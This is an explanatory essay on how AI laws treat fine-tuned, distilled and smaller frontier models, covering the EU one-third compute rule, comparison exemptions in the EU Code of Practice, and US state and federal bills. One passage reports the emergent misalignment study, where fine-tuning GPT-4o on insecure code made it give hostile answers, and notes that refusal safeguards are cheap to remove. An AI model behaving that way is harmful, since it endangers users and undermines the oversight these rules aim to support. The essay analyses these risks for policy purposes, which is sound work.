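Below the limit, a fine-tuner had no obligations, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model didn't pose an unreasonable risk. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the developer's tests also had to account for dangerous modifications. But the developer had not "materially enabled" a harm, and so was not responsible for it, if a malicious user could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's help.

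The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had a gap that was probably accidental. Its definition of a derivative included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The original developer would still have had to test for the effects of modification, but its duties concerning derivatives would have excluded nearly all fine-tuning done in practice.

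The limit mattered mainly for open models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody had to apply the limit.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act recognises that a company may fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when that company becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes the model) becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

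The EU moved from a fixed number to a fraction, whereas California did the reverse. The April 2025 draft, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, set the limits at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models, regardless of the original model's size.

The Commission prefers a fraction because training on a given amount of text takes more compute in a larger model. The usual estimate makes this clear. If the original provider trained P parameters on D tokens, and the modifier trains the same parameters on d more tokens, the parameters cancel out:

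(6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D

For ordinary fine-tuning, the test is therefore whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much text as the original provider did.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback figure. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

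The new provider's duties depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added, and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

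This inherited presumption adds little to the one in the Act if the original model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them, so its version also exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The inherited presumption makes a difference when the original model entered the class another way, for instance because the Commission designated it.

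### Three modifications

Suppose three companies each modify a systemic-risk model.

| Original model's compute | Modifier's compute | Limit | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, and it inherits the presumption |
| Unknown | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes, and it inherits the presumption |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No |

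The limit in the first row equals the threshold for the systemic-risk class. A modifier with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 50 percent utilisation would need about 234 days to reach it. If the original model had 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion training tokens, the modifier would have to train it on more than 4 trillion additional tokens.

The second company might have been under the limit if it had known the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification used only 17 percent as much. The fallback is the lowest limit that any original above the threshold could produce, so a modifier has good reason to ask for the real figure or estimate it. The modifier also has to know which of the two fallbacks applies, since they differ by a factor of 100. Without a public list of systemic-risk models, a modifier who can't find out the original's compute may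 not be able to find out whether it is a systemic-risk model either.

In the third row, 10^22 FLOP is a thousandth of the limit but still a large fine-tune by everyday standards. It is enough to train the 400-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 books.

In all three examples, the modifier has the model's weights. But many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's online service without holding a copy. The European Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The original provider may therefore count as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes through its service.

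Under the guidelines, a modified model can also exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22 percent of the original compute, so the modifier isn't a provider under the one-third criterion. The original provider doesn't have to count another company's training. This can happen with any original model that took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

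The April draft would have covered that case, because it added the two amounts together when the modifier could be expected to know the original's compute. The EU AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the systemic risk of such a model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, praised the condition for stopping companies from splitting up a model's development to avoid the rules. The Commission dropped it from the final guidelines without explanation.

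Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also do not settle whether one company's successive modifications are counted together. The law firm advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they are.

### The developer's own later versions

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that keeps training its own model doesn't create a new one, however much compute it adds. The Commission counts a model's life from the large pre-training run and treats everything the provider does afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. It does so because developers merge weights, compress models and train one version on another's outputs, which makes it hard to identify where one model ends and the next begins.

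The stricter April draft would have treated some of a provider's own modifications as distinct models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final compute limit for new models applies only to downstream companies.

The difference in treatment is easy to defend. The original provider must keep its documents current and go on assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use, whereas an outsider has no such duties until the law makes it a provider. The original provider's later training also counts towards the 10^25 threshold.

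### Distillation and compression

A company can also copy a model's abilities by distillation (training a smaller model on the original's outputs) without counting the compute used to train the original. It is doubtful whether an outsider who distils a model has "modified" it, because the result can be a separate set of weights.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently and advises companies that distil a model to include the original model's compute. This conflicts with the annex, where the European Commission expressly excludes that compute.

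Hacker and Holweg would close the gap with another rebuttable presumption. A model distilled from one above a threshold would be presumed to have the same kind of capabilities, barring evidence to the contrary. This makes sense, because the present rule depends more on how a company copied a model than on how much ability it copied. A company that reuses the weights and adds enough training inherits the presumption, while one that reproduces much of the same ability by training on the model's outputs doesn't.

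Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. It reuses the original weights, so their training compute still counts towards the compressed model's total. But it takes little or no further training, so an outsider who compresses a model this way will almost never reach the one-third limit. If the original provider does this, the compressed version is part of the same model.

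### Can a modifier rebut the inherited presumption?

The guidelines indicate that a modifier can contest the presumption. A footnote lists two events that currently require a provider to notify the Commission: reaching 10^25 FLOP, and modifying a model with high-impact capabilities beyond the one-third limit. A provider may file arguments with its notice, so a modifier can use the same procedure as an original developer, under the same uncertain standard of proof.

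The modifier's most promising argument is that the modified model is no longer, or never was, among the most advanced. A company might have trained an old frontier model so heavily on legal documents that the model became worse at everything else, or the original might have fallen behind. Because it files a new notice, a company that modifies a two-year-old model may be able to have this argument considered even though the model's developer can't.

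However, the modifier will often have worse evidence than the original provider. It can test the modified model, but it may know little about how the original provider selected the data or trained the weights.

A modifier can also argue that it isn't a provider in the first place because its training didn't change the model significantly. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission promises to assess individual cases. But there is no formal procedure for making this argument, and a company that relies on it instead of notifying risks a fine if the Commission disagrees. It is safer to notify and make both arguments.

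### Small modifications with large effects

A small amount of training can change a model a great deal, which is a weakness of using a compute limit for modifications. DLA Piper reports that it has seen institutions quickly change what open models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small data sets, with far less than a third of the original compute. It concludes that a "significant change" could occur well below the limit.

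In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of its V3 model that it had trained further to reason at length and that was much better at mathematics. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra training took only about a quarter as much compute as the main run. DeepSeek modified its own model, but another company doing the same work would have stayed under the one-third limit.

Much smaller changes can affect a model's behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original almost never did. If each example had 500 tokens, the data set would total 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the one-third limit for the 400-billion-parameter model above. Hacker and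 Holweg cite this effect, known as emergent misalignment, as a reason not to assume that fine-tuning on a small data set is harmless.

Removing the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests also takes few resources. It gives people access to abilities the model already had, which the original provider could have measured, but it usually doesn't add to the model's knowledge.

Adding a dangerous skill is harder. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The copy performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level of risk. This was one company's test of one model, and stronger open models have appeared since, but it suggests that attackers can't easily add whatever skill they want by fine-tuning.

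### The Commission's answer

The European Commission concedes that few modifications would have met the criterion in 2025. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and expects it to cover more companies as they use more compute to modify models. In its General FAQ, it presents the high limit as an advantage, because the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden.

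The Commission justifies the limit for systemic-risk models on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably anticipate how the risk will change when a modification uses more than a third of the original compute, so someone else has to assess it. This implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller changes in its own risk assessment. In the April draft, the EU AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk.

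This is a fairly good answer for the removal of safeguards. Every developer of an open model knows that some users will remove the model's refusals, and the developer can remove them itself before release and test the result. The answer is weaker for emergent misalignment, which surprised even the researchers who discovered it. A developer can test the modifications it thinks of, but it can't fine-tune the model on every data set its users might choose.

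Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute limit and adding consequence scanning, a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the limit or if the review revealed major risks. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech wouldn't. Their test would also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to documents from a nuclear regulator.

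The proposal would catch careless companies that the present rule misses. It would do less about malicious modifiers, who won't review their own work or notify anyone. It would also require every small business that fine-tunes a model to conduct a review, and would rely on the business's own judgement for the result. A compute limit wouldn't spare those businesses either, because harmful fine-tuning can take so little compute that any limit low enough to catch it would also cover them.

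### Objections from developers of open models

Developers of open models object to holding either the original developer or the modifier responsible. The original developer would have to answer for changes it can't see or stop. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made this complaint about SB 1047 in *Fortune* in August 2024, arguing that no developer could predict every use of its model. If modifiers were responsible, people might hesitate to build on open models for fear of taking on a large company's duties.

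The final text of California's bill largely met the second concern. Its dollar limit was easy to check, so most fine-tuners could have known at once that the bill didn't apply to them. The text also eased the first concern by requiring only reasonable care from the original developer and excluding harms that the developer's model hadn't materially enabled.

The EU rule gives modifiers less certainty, because a significant change below the one-third limit could still make them providers. It also helps original providers less, because the guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modified model below the limit. Orrick infers that the original provider normally is, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name, but the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes.

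Orrick suggests that providers obtain this information through contracts that require modifiers to report changes, allow audits, and reimburse the provider for any fines they cause. This may work for a company that licenses a model to a few large customers, but it hardly works for open models, because a licence that restricts modification can make the provider lose its exemption from the documentation rules. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict especially risky uses, but requiring a report of every fine-tune would probably go too far.

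Providers of open systemic-risk models don't qualify for that exemption anyway, so they could demand reports from users. But they would have trouble enforcing the demand against thousands of anonymous users, and they must still assess the model's risks after the weights are public.

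## Exemptions for models no more capable than ones already assessed

Under a comparison exemption, a developer can skip some or all of the full assessment of a new model by showing that it is no more capable or risky than one that has already passed. An earlier model can also count against a later one, since a modified model can inherit a presumption of danger from the original.

Developers' own policies included a version of this exemption before early drafts of California's SB 1047 offered it to developers behind the frontier. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now has the most detailed version.

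The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, calls the method a relative capability assessment, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two ways to use it. A developer can show that the new model is less capable than one it judged safe without safeguards. Or it can show that the new model is about as capable as one that safeguards made safe, and give the new model similar safeguards. The second argument fails if the safeguards don't carry over, for instance because the developer offered the old model only through a filtered service but publishes the new one's weights.

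### From fourfold compute to judgement

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even mid-training. Because effective compute adjusts for better methods, doubling the actual compute and making training twice as efficient would require a new test.

The policy combined the fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer. If the tests raise an alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, a model just below the alarm level can grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

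By 2026 both companies relied on judgement instead of a multiple. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no figure for "significantly". Anthropic covers all its other public models in the next of its risk reports, which are due every three to six months. It may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

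Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff compare the new version with the last fully assessed one. They look at its origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores, and may add short tests for dangerous capabilities.

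OpenAI puts more weight on tests it can run often. Its *Preparedness Framework* cited more frequent releases as a reason for needing "scalable evaluations". Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, every covered model goes through a set of these evaluations before release.

### System cards that lean on an earlier model

Anthropic used its comparison rule for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. It explained in the system card that the model was not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so the policy then in force didn't require a full assessment. Anthropic ran its automated tests anyway. It also kept Opus 4's ASL-3 safeguards for the new model, because it had never ruled out that Opus 4 had the capability those safeguards were for.

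OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. That claim may well have been right, but outsiders have little to check such a claim against when a developer publishes no card.

A comparison can also count against exempting a model. If tests showed that a new model saved biology experts twice as much time as its predecessor did, the developer could hardly rely on the older model's assessment for biological risks.

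### The EU Code and its signatories

Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Providers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other providers must show compliance another way. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the duties for systemic-risk models.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. DeepSeek isn't on the list, and Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Many signatories are small companies, and the Safety and Security chapter matters only to those with systemic-risk models.

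### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The chapter, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reduces the duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The model stays in the systemic-risk class unless the provider rebuts the compute presumption before the Commission. The chapter specifies four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The comparison applies to each risk separately, so a model might qualify for one and not another.

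The provider first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

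The chapter assumes that a provider knows enough about its own models to compare them. To compare its model with another company's, the provider would need all the information required to assess the other model in full, including the weights. In practice, most comparisons will therefore be between models from the same company, whereas SB 1047 would have let one developer rely on another's exempted model.

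The date in the first condition allows a model released in June 2025 to serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. This matters less each year as new models become more capable, because the exemption covers only models no more capable than their reference model.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
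2. On short, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to believe that the risk has materially increased.

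The provider must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows. This makes equal scores less reassuring than they look. Suppose both models solve 48 percent of 200 hacking tasks. The standard error of each score, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so at 95 percent confidence the new model could be almost 10 points better or worse. Comparing the models task by task and repeating the runs would narrow that range. Until the provider has done both, the uncertainty should count against it, and it should look for a clearly lower score from the new model.

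### Which duties fall away

| Duty | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report to the AI Office at least every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model's report | Not required |
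| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | Not required if all the company's models qualify |

The six-month update applies only to a company's most capable models, so a smaller model often won't need the exemption to avoid it. The chapter doesn't specify whether a model that qualifies for the exemption on only some risks can skip the public summary. It would be sensible to require the model to qualify on all of them, as for the six-month update.

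The provider still has to identify the model's risks, test the model itself, decide whether the risks are acceptable, apply safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office, in a report, why both the reference model and the new one meet their conditions. But it needn't repeat earlier work that still applies. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and protects the other two in a similar way, it has little left to do specifically for them.

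Almost everything in the table involves people outside the company. If a provider gets the comparison wrong, independent evaluators are less likely to find the mistake, and the public may never see the provider's reasoning. The remaining check is the AI Office, which receives that reasoning without having to request it.

### A distilled model that can use a computer

A provider might fully assess a large model that can only write text, then distil from it a smaller model that can also operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking, typing and running programs.

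| Benchmark | Assessed model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88 | 83 |
| Programming | 74 | 70 |
| Biology laboratory problems | 61 | 57 |
| Hacking tasks, answered in text | 48 | 48 |

The distilled model meets the benchmark condition, assuming the provider has measured the tie on hacking precisely enough. The provider can also reasonably argue that no new scenario has appeared, if its earlier assessment already included criminals who use the model's advice to break into a network.

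The outcome depends on the condition about known differences. The provider knows that the small model can use a computer, which the chapter lists as a possible source of systemic risk. This difference rules out the exemption only if it foreseeably causes a material increase in risk, which it probably does for cyberattacks. A person had to carry out each step of an attack with the large model, but the small one may be able to try the same steps on hundreds of networks without help. The provider therefore can't use the exemption for cyberattacks and must look for independent evaluators.

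For biological weapons, how much risk computer use adds depends on what the model can do with the computer. Filling in web forms adds little, but running specialised design software might add a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that computer use may need its own assessment even in a model that looks weaker on ordinary benchmarks, but that basic computer use may not if an adversary gains nothing important from it.

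The text-only hacking benchmark is also the wrong test for this model, because the chapter requires testers to give a model the tools it will have in use. If the provider reran the tasks with the computer available and the small model solved 63 percent, it would fail the benchmark condition too.

Under the chapter's glossary, each comparison concerns a single version of a model, and a model with different tools counts as a different version. The provider could therefore use the exemption to release a version that can't use a computer, and assess the version that can for cyberattack capabilities before releasing it.

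### Small steps in a chain

Comparisons can miss a large cumulative increase in capability when each new model becomes the baseline for the next. If each release scores 2 points higher than the last on a hacking benchmark, and the provider dismisses each increase as minor, the score rises from 48 to 68 over ten releases without a full assessment. SB 1047's baseline had the same weakness.

Comparing every release with the last fully assessed model keeps successive increases from adding up without a new assessment. Anthropic did this in its 2025 policy, and Google does it now. Two increases of 3.9 times each stay under a fourfold limit if the developer measures them separately, but together they make an increase of about 15 times, which exceeds the limit when measured from the last fully assessed model.

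The Code is less clear about whether an exempted model can serve as the next reference, but the better reading is that it can't. The chapter describes such a model as having had "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which suggests that it hasn't completed that process. A provider might argue that the model qualifies because it has been assessed, has an acceptable result and has a report on file at the AI Office, but that reading would allow an endless chain of exemptions.

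### Missed skills and ageing assessments

Benchmarks cover only the skills that someone thought to test. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that they are often only indirectly related to real harm, that developers rarely check how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and that a model can improve in a narrow, dangerous field while its general scores stay the same. Low scores can also mislead, because a model trained to refuse more requests may do worse on a hacking test than its predecessor even though it is just as able to hack.

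The condition on differences covers only differences the provider knows about. But the provider must still run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, not just benchmarks. If those tests are thorough, the remaining danger is modest for a small model distilled from an assessed one. It is greater for a model with a new design or training method, because its benchmark scores may be a weaker guide to its other abilities.

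The reference model's assessment can also become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users often find better ways to use a model soon after its release, so a model that fails a capability test today may pass it next year with better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the reference model has become dangerous since it was assessed, a new model may be dangerous too, even if it is no more capable than the reference.

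Under the Code, a provider must update its report if new tools or better tests seriously undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. Six months is long for this industry, but the provider can't keep selling a model during that time if it finds that model's risks unacceptable.

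### Comparisons with less protected models

The Code also exempts a model from the chapter's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. It doesn't matter who made the open model or whether it is safe. The exemption makes sense as far as theft is concerned, because someone who stole the weights would gain no capability they couldn't get by downloading the open model.

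Google extends this reasoning to safeguards against misuse. When deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, Google considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. This is much more troubling as a general rule, because if every developer compared itself with the least protected model available, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

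Anthropic rejected that argument in 2023 and left other companies' language models out of its baseline, expressly to avoid a "race to the bottom". It can now cite the risk that competitors already pose, but if this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

### The cost of assessing everything

The main defence of comparison exemptions is that fully assessing every minor release would waste effort. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. A company that released a new version every month and fully assessed each one would spend 240 business days a year on testing for each risk, which is nearly the whole working year. It would also need outside evaluators each time, and the Code already provides for companies that search for qualified evaluators and find none.

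This is a strong argument for smaller and cheaper versions of an assessed model, which make up many releases. If evaluators spend a month confirming that such a model is weaker than its parent, they lose a month they could have spent on the next frontier model, where they are much more likely to find dangerous capabilities. The argument is weaker for a model that scores the same as its parent but can do something new. In that case, the provider can keep the exemption for the risks that haven't changed and pay for outside testing of the risk that has.

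## US laws and bills after SB 1047: fixed coverage and proposed reversals of the burden

The EU lets a developer use evidence about a particular model to reduce its duties or escape some of them. The American states that legislated after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 offer no similar option. California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026 each enacted a law that applies to every general-purpose model above a fixed amount of compute, without presuming that the model is dangerous. A developer therefore has no presumption to rebut, and the state can't apply the law to a dangerous model below the threshold. Some proposals in Washington would instead make developers satisfy the government before they release a model.

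### Three states, one definition

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 3 × 10^25 in later training is therefore over the threshold.

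The law also has a revenue threshold. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. A smaller frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, but doesn't have to publish a risk assessment.

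New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

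The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Senate's original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model, probably because of DeepSeek's R1. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this clause would not have covered a small, powerful model made by another technique.

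Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act uses the same thresholds but adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to decide whether any model is dangerous.

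OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### No way out and no way in

A developer can still dispute whether one of these laws covers its model. It can argue that it used less compute than the state thinks, or that a system trained only to predict the weather isn't a foundation model. But if the model is over the threshold, evidence that it's harmless doesn't exempt it.

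State officials can't add a particular model either, whereas the European Commission can designate one. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. New York's new office may issue rules to implement the act and may consider extra reporting requirements, and the Illinois emergency management agency may recommend amendments.

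An earlier draft of SB 53 combined fixed coverage with a limited burden on developers to justify exclusions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a rule requiring developers to explain publicly how, "if at all", they excluded models from their safety protocols because the models posed no material catastrophic risk. This was a weaker version of SB 1047's exemption. Developers decided which models to exclude, and readers could judge their reasons. The rule made sense in that draft because one large training run brought all of a company's foundation models, including the small ones, under the protocol.

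The same draft allowed the state attorney general to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Both provisions were gone by September. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, lists the removal of the attorney general's power among changes made to address opponents' concerns. By then the bill also did not cover models below the compute threshold, so developers had less need of an exclusion.

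CSIS compares the attorney general's lost power to the Commission's power of designation, but the comparison overstates the attorney general's power. If the attorney general had concluded that developers well behind the frontier could cause a catastrophe, the draft would have required a report to the Legislature and prohibited adding those developers without a new law.

The enacted laws don't require anyone to prove that a model is dangerous. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As the plaintiff, the attorney general would normally have the burden of persuasion, but a missing document is much easier to prove than a dangerous capability.

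### Certainty and fit

These rules give companies a good deal of certainty, because a developer can estimate its compute before training and knows last year's revenue. California tells its Department of Technology to look for simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. A test of dangerous capability would do badly on all three criteria.

Fixed thresholds match the law to the risk poorly. Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion trains the most capable model in the world with 9 × 10^25 operations. It owes nothing under these laws for that model. A second company, with revenue of $400 million, trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and has to publish little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A third, with revenue of $600 million, trains a mediocre model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and owes the full set of duties.

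CSIS reports that in May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates showed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, the state laws, with their threshold of 10^26, would have covered neither Google nor Anthropic, although the estimates are uncertain because developers rarely disclose their compute. Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25.

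More models will cross the threshold as spending grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be well behind the frontier, so the same threshold may cover too few models now and too many later.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for this gap in coverage, but he signed SB 53 with the same gap. It is easier to defend in SB 53 because the duties are much lighter.

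The light duties also address the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, since a developer might spend as much on rebutting coverage as it would save by avoiding the duties. Dangerous models that fall below the threshold are a more serious problem.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets government check it. The dilemma is a good reason to start with disclosure rather than a presumption of danger, but the law will produce very little evidence about efficient models if its threshold excludes them. The report treats which companies to cover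 as one of the choices California still has to get right.

Compliance checks are also rather limited. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit partly addresses this problem.

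Two obvious changes could improve the fit without going back to a presumption. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of the models themselves, so that an efficient new model would still be covered. The revenue threshold is a small step in this direction, but it applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that Congress could instead write a basic threshold into law and let an agency refine it by regulation.

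### What the federal proposals would require

No federal law on frontier models has passed. The proposals differ most in whether a developer must disclose its safety work, submit to tests, or persuade someone before it can release a model.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published the most demanding of the early proposals in April 2024. Its model law would have required developers of the most powerful systems to get a permit from a new federal agency, and each developer, as the applicant, would have had to make the case for its own system. A fast-track exemption was meant to spare narrow tools that posed no major security risk, such as fraud detection software. Like the EU's exemption from its high-risk list, it depended on the kind of job a system did, so it offered little to the developer of a harmless general-purpose model.

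The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require anyone who develops a model using more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would bar developers that refused from deploying their models. Developers would have to give the department what it asked for or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. They wouldn't have to pass the tests, so the bill would impose a burden of production but no burden of persuasion.

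The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is closer to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), it applies above 10^26 operations, but the thresholds can change by rule as the technology develops. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, and the very largest would hire independent verifiers licensed by an under secretary of commerce. Congress would keep the certainty of a fixed number while letting an official correct it without a new law. Such a correction would move the threshold for everyone, rather than determine whether a particular model above it is harmless or one below it is dangerous.

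An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Documents from Trahan's office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize".

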